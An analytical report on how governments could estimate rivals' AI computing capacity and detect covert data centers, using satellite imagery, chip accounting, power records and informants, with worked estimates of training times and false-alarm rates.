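*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, deals with an easier case, in which the states being checked cooperate. It proposes putting sensors inside the data center, but still lists working out how much power a given AI workload should draw as an unsolved research problem. It treats satellite images as a supplement to devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Besides satellite images, a hostile state watching from outside would have only spying and perhaps a defector.

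For now, the best evidence of what a site does comes from its owner. The law requires a company selling shares to describe its business, so SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. A government running a secret project would not make such a disclosure.

### How long a training run would take

Capacity does limit what a site can train. If a run needs a known number of operations, the time it takes is

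days = run FLOP / (H100e × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × utilization × 86,400)

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Assuming 30 percent utilization, meaning that the run averages 30 percent of the chips' peak speed, one H100e completes about 5.13 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A million of them would complete 5.13 × 10<sup>25</sup> a day and finish the run in about 10 days.

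Epoch AI's figure of 246 million H100-hours for the same run is a check on the 30 percent. The run's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations are about 29 percent of what H100s would perform in that many hours at peak speed. The check is weak because Epoch AI based both the operations and H100-hours figures on vague public statements from the company.

| Capacity | Grok 4's run at 30% utilization | Grok 4's run at 10% utilization | A run five times larger at 30% utilization |
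|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 H100e | 10 days | 29 days | 49 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 97 days | 292 days | 1.3 years |
| 81,000 H100e (Horinger) | 120 days | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 2.7 years | 8 years | 13 years |

The lower utilization is realistic for some kinds of training. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training and no more than 20 percent for reinforcement learning, a later stage. These rates are mostly relative to the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit speed in the formula. A run at 30 percent on that measure would count as 15 percent here, and all the times in the first column would double. The last column allows for growth in the computing used to train the largest language models, which has increased about fivefold a year since 2020.

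Estimates of the compute used in individual training runs are also poor. Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On 100,000 H100 equivalents at 30 percent utilization, that run would take 10 to 39 days.

A site needs far less than a gigawatt to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. Finishing Grok 4's run in 100 days takes about 97,000 H100e, which would need about 82 MW of IT power with the mix of chips at Colossus 2, or about 200 MW with Huawei's chips at Horinger. Roughly 25 sites had reached 100,000 H100e by June 2026. A state that worried about a model of that size only once a rival reached a gigawatt would be using a threshold more than ten times too high for Colossus 2's chips and about five times too high for Huawei's.

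A gigawatt does make larger training runs possible. In 100 days, a gigawatt of Colossus 2's chips could complete about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 12 times the compute of Grok 4's training run. At the trend of fivefold growth a year in training compute, that increase would take about a year and a half. The comparison holds only if the owner uses the whole site for one run for the full 100 days.

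Watching for the training run itself would be no better. Chips with the computing power of a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in less time than often passes between sharp satellite images of a site. In practice, developers would rather make runs bigger than shorter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in Arizona for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch used satellite images to help estimate the size of the cluster, but it knew to look there because the model already existed. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, developers may compensate with more chips or more sites.

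Governments could instead set their threshold in FLOP per training run, but that would also become outdated quickly. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### Where the computing goes

The formula is generous to the owner, because developers spend only a small part of their computing on final training runs. The best-known case is OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research computing and, with training, $5 billion of research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final runs behind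 the models OpenAI released cost about half a billion dollars, or roughly 7 percent of everything OpenAI spent on computing. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection, and the figures leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu found a similar pattern in those disclosures. Anthropic's numbers are newer but don't separate final training runs from experiments.

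| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of its computing | about half | Unknown |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | Not compared | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Not compared | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | Unknown |
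| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion | Unknown |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic are Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Tom's Hardware calculated the 2026 figures from the share-sale filing. In the 2026 figures, free access to Claude accounts for most of the spending that the two columns leave out. All of the figures measure spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

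At these shares, training takes much longer. If the owner of a million H100e gives a tenth of them to the final run, training Grok 4 takes 97 days instead of 10. At any moment, then, most of the chips in a rival's largest data center are probably testing ideas or serving customers.

A wary government would still count chips that serve customers, because their owner could switch them to R&D. If OpenAI had cut off its customers in 2025, it could have roughly doubled its computing for R&D. Anthropic could have increased its own by at most about 50% in the first half of 2026, because it already spent two-thirds or more of its computing budget on R&D and internal use. Either company would have lost its income from customers, so a sudden switch is unlikely unless the US government ordered or paid for it.

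### Why capacity is becoming a weaker guide

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity rose from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents during 2025. Yet GPT-5, the company's flagship model that year, used less computing in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, according to Epoch AI. Anyone forecasting OpenAI's next model from its power supply would have expected a much larger run.

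Part of the explanation is that GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers turned toward reasoning models and more efficient methods, and spent much of their money on experiments to find which training recipe is worth a long run. Epoch AI also thinks market pressure led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without waiting for a bigger run, and it expected GPT-6 to use more computing than GPT-4.5. The link between data center construction and large training runs had therefore weakened for a while, and may have strengthened again.

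Reinforcement learning is the main new training method. After the initial training on text, the model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that SpaceXAI used ten times as much computing on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Most of the work is generating attempts, which is inference. A site whose chips or location suit it better to inference can therefore probably still contribute to training, so outside analysts can no longer be reassured by signs that a site serves customers.

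Better methods also reduce the computing needed for any given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls to a third each year. After two years, matching Grok 4 would take about 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a site with 10,000 H100e could do it in about 108 days instead of 2.7 years. If a government had set a red line at the capacity needed for a dangerous level of ability, that line would by then be far too high. Capacity might remain a reasonable guide to who is ahead, but only while rivals know the same methods, and it would still become a worse guide to what either side can do.

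Followers may also need less computing because they can copy the leaders. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D computing on final training runs, since the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to confirm or reject the prediction. Still, an American official who saw only a modest data center in China could underestimate a model trained there.

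AI systems have also started doing some of the research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, which are AI systems that write and run software, has recently been doubling about every month. This growth doesn't require a new building, because the agents run on chips the company already has. In AI 2027's speculative *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35 percent of its computing for research experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, and only 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers themselves. If something like that happened, the most worrying period in a rival's program could begin when it changed how it used a data center that had been open for a year.

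More capacity would still help, since both experiments and AI researchers need chips. But the relevant measure would be the developer's total computing across all its sites, because separate experiments don't have to share a building. A threshold based on the largest single site reflects the needs of one huge training run, which is now a small part of the spending. The total is also much harder for a rival to observe, because many sites remain unlisted.

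### Whether size reveals ambition

There is a serious case that a very large site is evidence of its owner's aims, even if nobody knows what the chips are doing on a given day. A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, which is a lot to risk on a product that might not sell. Builders have also rushed. SpaceXAI ran more gas turbines than its permits allowed and accepted a badly matched set of chips to get Colossus 1 working sooner. Builders have also put their chips in one place, which is necessary for a final training run but not for ordinary inference. A company that only wanted to answer users' questions could rent smaller halls in many cities and have fewer problems with neighbors and the power grid.

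Commercial demand explains a lot of the hurry to build, however. Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that nearly 12,000 organizations now pay the company at least $100,000 a year, up from fewer than 1,000. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, and that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A company in that position would hurry to add capacity regardless of its views on the balance of power.

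The cost argument is stronger, because Anthropic has committed to far more than its present customers can pay for. Tom's Hardware adds up Anthropic's named computing deals to about $800 billion, and estimates that the biggest would cost $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. Anthropic can't cancel most of these deals. But rapid growth would close that gap too, and Anthropic could reasonably expect some after its sales had just risen 14-fold.

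Concentration is the least reliable sign that a data center is for training. Colossus 1 is one of the most concentrated sites in the world, and Anthropic rented all of it to serve subscribers. Large sites are also cheaper to run per chip and need only one grid connection, so even a company with no plans to train models might prefer one.

A government can roughly estimate how much this evidence should change its view. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a developer seeking a decisive lead would build a gigawatt site, and a 60 percent chance that a developer seeking only customers would. Seeing the site then multiplies the odds that the developer is seeking a decisive lead by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Odds of one in ten become about one in seven. These probabilities are guesses, but to draw a strong conclusion, a government would have to believe that customers alone almost never justify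 such a building. The sales figures make that hard to believe.

The two explanations also overlap. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI systems improve their successors. He says the company tells investors it will lose to its competitors if it fails. A company can therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to pursue exactly what a rival government fears. Mowshowitz learned of Anthropic's plan from a filing, and satellite images could not have shown it.

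A data center's size would be much better evidence of what it is for if the owner had no customers. Analysts took the absence of power lines at the Syrian reactor as a sign that it was not meant to make electricity, and a gigawatt of AI chips with no paying users, rental deals or product on sale would raise similar doubts about its purpose. But New Carlisle and Colossus 2 both serve developers with paying customers. Chinese campuses such as Horinger also sell computing, so a state project could take over a few halls there without making the campus look any less commercial.

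## Looking for computing that imagery misses

A rival could also do its most worrying work at a site that isn't on anyone's list. Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is probably in commercial buildings that no one has cataloged yet, but some could be covert compute, meaning AI chips that a state operates while hiding their location or existence.

### Why a gigawatt is hard to hide

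Epoch AI argued in November 2025 that a project the size of the largest data centers is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was, which makes the common comparison between that project and the race to build advanced AI misleading. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, and construction involves thousands of people from several organizations, too many to vet. About 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's Abilene site in July 2025.

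The argument about cooling is more convincing than the one about workers. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most Americans first heard of it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. But the Soviet government knew much earlier because it had spies inside the project, so a large workforce makes it easier for a rival to find informants.

National electricity statistics wouldn't reveal a gigawatt site in the countries most likely to build one in secret. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt is about 3 percent of Britain's power generation and 1.7 percent of France's, but only about 0.08 percent of China's. An analyst studying China would have to look for the power lines and substations serving a particular site.

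Analysts usually need a lead before they can spot a site in satellite images. But a gigawatt site takes a year or more to build, during which its owner must buy transformers, recruit crews and take delivery of hundreds of thousands of chips. Any of these could provide the lead, and the images would then confirm it. So Epoch AI is probably right that a state can't hide the existence of a gigawatt site, though it might still hide the site's purpose.

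### How detection fails as sites shrink

A secret program doesn't need a gigawatt of power. A site with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as facilities get smaller, whether or not the owner tries to hide them.

| Size | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Without concealment | With concealment |
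|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling machines | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule it out |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Nobody can rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings | Harder still |
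| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | Little left to conceal |

A site near the top of the table is easy to spot. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a data center in Virginia with 88,000 H100e, 82 MW of IT power, an estimated cost of $3.1 billion and cooling towers visible in satellite images.

A 10,000 H100e data center needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters, but it still needs cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building surrounded by towers is unusual enough to deserve a closer look. At 1,000 H100e there are no towers, only a few long metal boxes of a type also found on supermarkets and offices. At 100 H100e the whole facility fits in a 12-meter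 shipping container.

These thresholds are based on power, so the amount of computing that can go undetected below them grows as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100e because they assume H100 chips. At the computing per megawatt projected for the last building at Google's Omaha site, due in 2028, 10 MW of IT power would support about 51,000 H100e, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over six months. With the Huawei chips at Horinger, it would support fewer than 5,000, so a country with the best chips could hide about ten times as much computing in a building that draws the same power.

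The 10 MW figure comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed the other four, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of those four was a small university cluster. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

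Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on this single open analysis. They don't report how many large sites Clymer tested, and a perfect score means little without that number. If he had tested 20 sites and found them all, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as one in seven. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. If it did so for 1 percent of large buildings, a search of 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms, about as many as the real data centers above 10 MW, which an earlier study put at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The program can also be scored only on known sites, which are probably easier to spot than sites a government has disguised.

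Public evidence so far supports only the claim that analysts can find unhidden sites of around 10 MW and larger if they search the right area. Intelligence agencies may do much better with sharper images and other sources.

### Many small sites

A state with 100,000 chips could divide them among a hundred sites, each with about as much cooling equipment as a hotel, but it would have to keep every site secret. If each site had an independent 2 percent chance of being exposed in a given year, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one being exposed that year. One discovery would probably lead investigators to others, because the sites would share suppliers, designs and staff.

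Scattered chips can handle experiments and users' questions, which take up most of a developer's computing. It is harder to spread a large training run across distant sites.

In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, should change. The chips then average these changes and all apply the result, so every copy of the model stays identical. They do this at every step. For a model with *P* parameters stored in *b* bytes each, and steps lasting *T* seconds, each site has to send roughly

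traffic = *P* × *b* / *T* bytes per second.

Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combine them only once every *H* steps, the traffic falls to

traffic = *P* × *b* / (*H* × *T*).

Training a model with a trillion two-byte parameters across sites, at 10 seconds a step, would ordinarily require each site to send 200 gigabytes (1.6 terabits) a second. Combining the sites' copies of the model only every 100 steps would cut that to 16 gigabits a second, which a commercial fiber line can carry. Rounding the numbers before sending them reduces the traffic further.

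The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so merging them gives a somewhat worse model than training in one place would, and the sites have to do extra computing to make up for it. The drift gets worse with more sites and longer gaps between exchanges. A broken link or a slow site can also hold up all the others.

Nobody has shown that decentralized training works at the frontier. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and that run used proper AI chips in different places. If Grok 4 is the frontier model, 0.1 percent is about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly what a single site with 10,000 H100e could do in a day. The post also repeats an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would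 take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could enlist in secret.

Epoch AI's best guess in November 2025 was that companies would normally keep training at a single site for two more years, because individual sites were growing fast enough to keep up with the largest runs. It was far from certain of this, since spreading a run over several sites lets a company use the spare power at each. But the forecast is about companies that don't mind being seen. A state that wanted secrecy might accept a slower and more expensive run. It would also probably choose a few medium-sized sites joined by its own fiber over thousands of tiny ones on the public internet. That design is closer to the linked campuses that developers already use at smaller scales, so the 0.1 percent figure understates what a determined government could do.

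### Factories, tunnels and the seabed

Converting an industrial site into a data center would remove some of the signs analysts look for. An old smelter or paper mill already has a substation, heavy power lines and often cooling towers, so converting it might require no new outdoor equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that cooling may be the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other industrial buildings. They suggest thermal imaging could help, because a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. But a factory that runs around the clock would also stay warm at night, so steady heat would mostly help rule out warehouses and offices.

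Bitcoin mines would make even better cover. According to the official count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the United States alone has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. An owner who replaced the mining machines with AI chips would have to install liquid cooling, which analysts might notice if they were already watching that mine.

An underground site can hide its halls, but its heat still has to come out somewhere as warm water or air. Removing 100 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, the flow of a small river. Excavation also produces rock that crews have to truck away. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten add that seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans,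 but only from nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion about a known place but can't search a country. The owner could also dampen the vibration.

Military sites combine underground space with guards and a ready explanation for both. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster argues that a high-security complex in southwest Beijing could house a giant AI data center. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but was writing in a personal capacity. The complex, which the *Financial Times* had reported on, covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that a nearby lake could cool the site and partly mask its heat.

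Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and that his review was a preliminary one by a non-specialist. He adds that a government with a secret program would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but it means a lack of evidence can never count against the idea. The features he lists are not evidence for it either, since a wartime command center would be large, heavily guarded and partly underground with or without AI chips. The site has enough land, since Abilene covers only 875 acres, but so do many other military bases. More specific evidence would be more useful, such as new high-capacity power lines, shipments of chips or a warm outflow into the lake. A gigawatt site would need about 24 cubic meters of cooling water a second at the same 10°C rise, which would be hard to disguise in a lake.

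Seabed data centers are the most exotic option. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that power and cooling would be manageable for a state running the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips underwater. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, and submarine cables already carry far more than that.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster underwater. Today's underwater data centers are sealed capsules that nobody can enter until a ship lifts them out. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs, such as reseating a network plug or cleaning a fiber connector, need human hands. A state could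 install large amounts of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays.

The underwater data centers built so far are also far smaller than a 150 MW cluster. Microsoft's capsule off Orkney, which ran from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW, so a cluster of that size would take more than 600 of them. The Chinese company Highlander's newest site, near Shanghai, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

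A seabed site would be hard to find once it was running. Teague and colleagues think satellites probably couldn't see its heat except in shallow, calm water, and that underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Construction would be easier to spot. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their shipyards, which could also make the capsules, are large and well known. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suitable for power cables, and they carry transponders that analysts can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely go underground or disguise a factory. Someone could also easily sabotage a seabed site without being caught. After explosions destroyed the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, governments had great difficulty proving who was responsible.

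### Renting chips abroad

A state could avoid building anything by renting AI chips in another country through a company it controls. Satellites would photograph the data center, but analysts would attribute it to its owner.

The computing provider, however, knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even if it doesn't know who is behind that customer. Several proposals for AI agreements would therefore require providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found this measure in two.

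Rented chips are a poor basis for a secret national program because the host government can order the provider to cut off access. They would be more useful for experiments and for generating training data, where a sudden loss would do less harm. A foreign customer that split its orders among several providers would be very hard to notice, since it would look ordinary to each of them.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

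Chip accounting compares the number of AI chips that factories have made or sold with the number that analysts can locate. The difference is an upper limit on how much computing may be hidden. The method is practical because few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, that three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

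They use it to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster:

20.2 million H100e sold through 2025 − 15.7 million traced to a named company ≈ 4.5 million

Of these 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this too, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

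That final step is a judgment, because nobody has traced the missing 3.5 million. The bound is also very sensitive to the sales total. If 5 percent more chips were sold than estimated, that alone would add another million. The accounting is probably least reliable for Huawei's chips, because Chinese factories have no reason to tell foreigners how many they make.

Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The bound therefore works well against a smuggler or an unknown buyer, but much less well against a government that can order its own companies to hand over chips they bought openly.

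Still, the figure is useful alongside satellite imagery. A million H100e would need about 850 MW of IT power with Colossus 2's mix of chips, or about 2.1 GW with the Huawei chips at Horinger. Nobody could plausibly hide a single site that large, so hidden computing on this scale would have to be spread over ten or more sites of up to 100,000 H100e, each at serious risk of discovery.

The count also becomes outdated quickly. If 5 percent of chips remain unaccounted for as the world's stock grows, the number that could be hidden grows at the same rate. An international agreement could fix this by tracking every new chip from the factory, so that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Without an agreement, rivals have to repeat the count every few months using sales estimates.

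### Records, informants and intercepted signals

Baker and colleagues point out that data centers use many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML is short for anti-money-laundering) lists public records that investigators could combine, including tenders, shipping data, building permits, grid connection requests and job advertisements. It suggests looking for signs such as a buyer splitting an order between several companies. Most of the databases it names cover the United States or Europe.

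Ordinary business secrecy makes these records harder to interpret. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often hide behind obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. An unknown company buying land and transformers is therefore much more likely to be a technology firm avoiding publicity than a government hiding a weapons program.

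Electricity records can reveal a building that looks ordinary but uses power like a data center, heavily and at a nearly constant rate. A customer using 10 MW this way stands out to its utility, though bitcoin mines, paper mills and chemical plants use power in similar ways. An owner could stay out of the records by generating its own power, but gas turbines stand outdoors, where satellites can see them.

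Intercepted network traffic is of limited use for detecting AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. The traffic that leaves is modest and irregular, such as downloads of training data, and an owner can disconnect the training network from the internet altogether. An agency would probably learn more by intercepting the phone calls and messages of the people who build and run the site. If a state trained a model across several sites, eavesdroppers could also target the constant exchanges between them, unless that traffic ran over private lines.

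People who know about a site may be the best source when it looks ordinary from outside, because they can describe what its computers are doing, which no sensor can detect. Engineers, electricians, suppliers and officials would each know something about it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a journal published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood the world with disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. Recruiting an informant inside a Chinese AI project may therefore become both more valuable and more difficult.

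Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent methods makes detection more likely. If satellites, power records and informants each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a site, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But a competent owner would defeat several methods with the same precautions. An underground site with its own generators and a disconnected network escapes satellites, utility records and traffic analysis, which leaves only informants.

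Governments faced a similar problem in 1963 when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defense magazine. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections would have given each side a chance to spy. The two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections were enough, which the essay describes as a political judgment about how much uncertainty each government could accept. They signed a treaty that left out underground tests. If governments ever agreed to limit AI computing, they could similarly leave out small or buried data centers.

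### How far a hidden project could get

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, has to assume that neither country can cheat on a scale that matters. *AI 2040* presents its central plan, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent of the 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025 would be about 200,000, more than either Horinger or Zhangbei, two of China's largest known sites, has.

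The scenario allows for a covert project of about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of which does AI research and development. The cheater would have about half a percent as much computing for research as everyone else combined. The scenario predicts that it would fall behind for that reason, since it treats computing as a key driver of AI progress. It also predicts, with less certainty, that inspectors would very likely find a project of that size even without new technology. Detection becomes more certain later in the scenario, when governments have better tools, including reliable lie detectors.

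That estimate is more optimistic about detection than Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, but more pessimistic about size. The 500,000 H100e are about half of the million that chip accounting leaves unlocated, and five times the 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out at a single site. If the project used chips like those projected for Omaha in 2028, though, it would need only about 100 MW, the size of one large commercial building today. Its chances of staying secret therefore depend heavily on which chips it diverted.

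Critics of the plan worry more about training methods than about chips. One reader argued in the online discussion that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so controls on giant data centers wouldn't be enough. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on having a lot of computing for experiments. Neither offered evidence. If the first reader is right, a hidden site that is too small to matter today could become dangerous without adding chips.

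The danger of a secret project also depends on how much computing everyone else has. In a world with 200 million H100e, a hidden half million would be only 0.25% of the total. If governments had instead dismantled most of their AI chips, the same half million might be the largest cluster anywhere.

A hidden project would change estimates of the U.S.-China balance much more if it were in China. Half a million unlisted H100e in the United States would equal about a third of Colossus 2's capacity, and officials in Beijing already know that America is far ahead. The same amount in China would be nearly four times the capacity of Alibaba's Zhangbei site, and would mean that Washington had badly misjudged how close its rival was.

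## Turning observations into a warning

Satellite images, permits and sales figures don't settle how worried an official should be about a rival's new data center, because most of what they show also has an innocent explanation. An analyst has to estimate how likely the alarming explanation is and tell the official how good the evidence behind that estimate is.

### How often an alarm would be right

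An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose a rival has 100 new gigawatt sites, of which 98 serve customers and two serve a secret bid for dominance. Analysts flag any site that looks suspicious in satellite images, for instance because it has military guards and its own power plant. Assume that they flag 90 percent of the secret sites and 20 percent of the commercial ones. On average they would flag

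0.9 × 2 = 1.8 secret sites

0.2 × 98 = 19.6 commercial sites

The chance that a flagged site is secret is then 1.8 / (1.8 + 19.6), or about 8 percent. The analysts catch nine in ten secret sites, but about 11 of every 12 alarms are false because commercial sites far outnumber secret ones.

Now suppose the analysts also search company records for paying customers. Assume they find none at 80 percent of the secret sites, and none at 10 percent of the commercial ones, where the contracts are confidential. Among the sites they have already flagged, that leaves

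0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 secret sites

0.1 × 19.6 = 1.96 commercial sites

The chance that a site with both warning signs is secret is 1.44 / (1.44 + 1.96), or about 42 percent. This is a big improvement, but if a government acted against every such site, most of its targets would still be commercial. It would also miss the 28 percent of secret sites that lack at least one sign.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all sites that are secret, which is assumed here to be two in 100. If only one site in 1,000 were secret, the same two signs would raise the chance to 3.5 percent. If ten in 100 were, they would raise it to 80 percent. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the real figure. Officials in Beijing who assume that American AI companies work for the Pentagon could therefore agree with a skeptical colleague about what every picture shows and still reach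 the opposite conclusion.

### When two clues are really one

The 42 percent is correct only if the two indicators are independent, meaning that a commercial site that looks suspicious in satellite images is no more likely than any other commercial site to have no visible customers. They probably aren't independent, because a developer worried about competitors may both guard its site closely and hide its tenants' names.

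| Share of commercial sites with suspicious images that also have no visible customers | Chance that a site with both signs is secret |
|---|---|
| 10 percent (independent) | 42 percent |
| 20 percent | 27 percent |
| 40 percent | 16 percent |

In the last row, the search for customers could still give a false alarm at only 10 percent of all commercial sites, but those false alarms would be concentrated at the sites that already looked suspicious. An analyst who checked each indicator separately would find nothing wrong with either, and would report 42 percent to the government when the true figure was 16 percent.

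Indicators can also depend on each other because they come from the same source. In their annual estimate, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists warn that reports on nuclear forces often build on each other's numbers, sometimes without the reader knowing. They put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's figure in the low 600s. But they could reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, so their total is only partly a check on it.

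The matching estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site may have the same weakness. Before combining two reports, an analyst should trace each to its original sources.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have rules for expressing this kind of uncertainty. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, tells analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts shouldn't state both in the same sentence. They should also consider other explanations and name the indicators that would change their minds.

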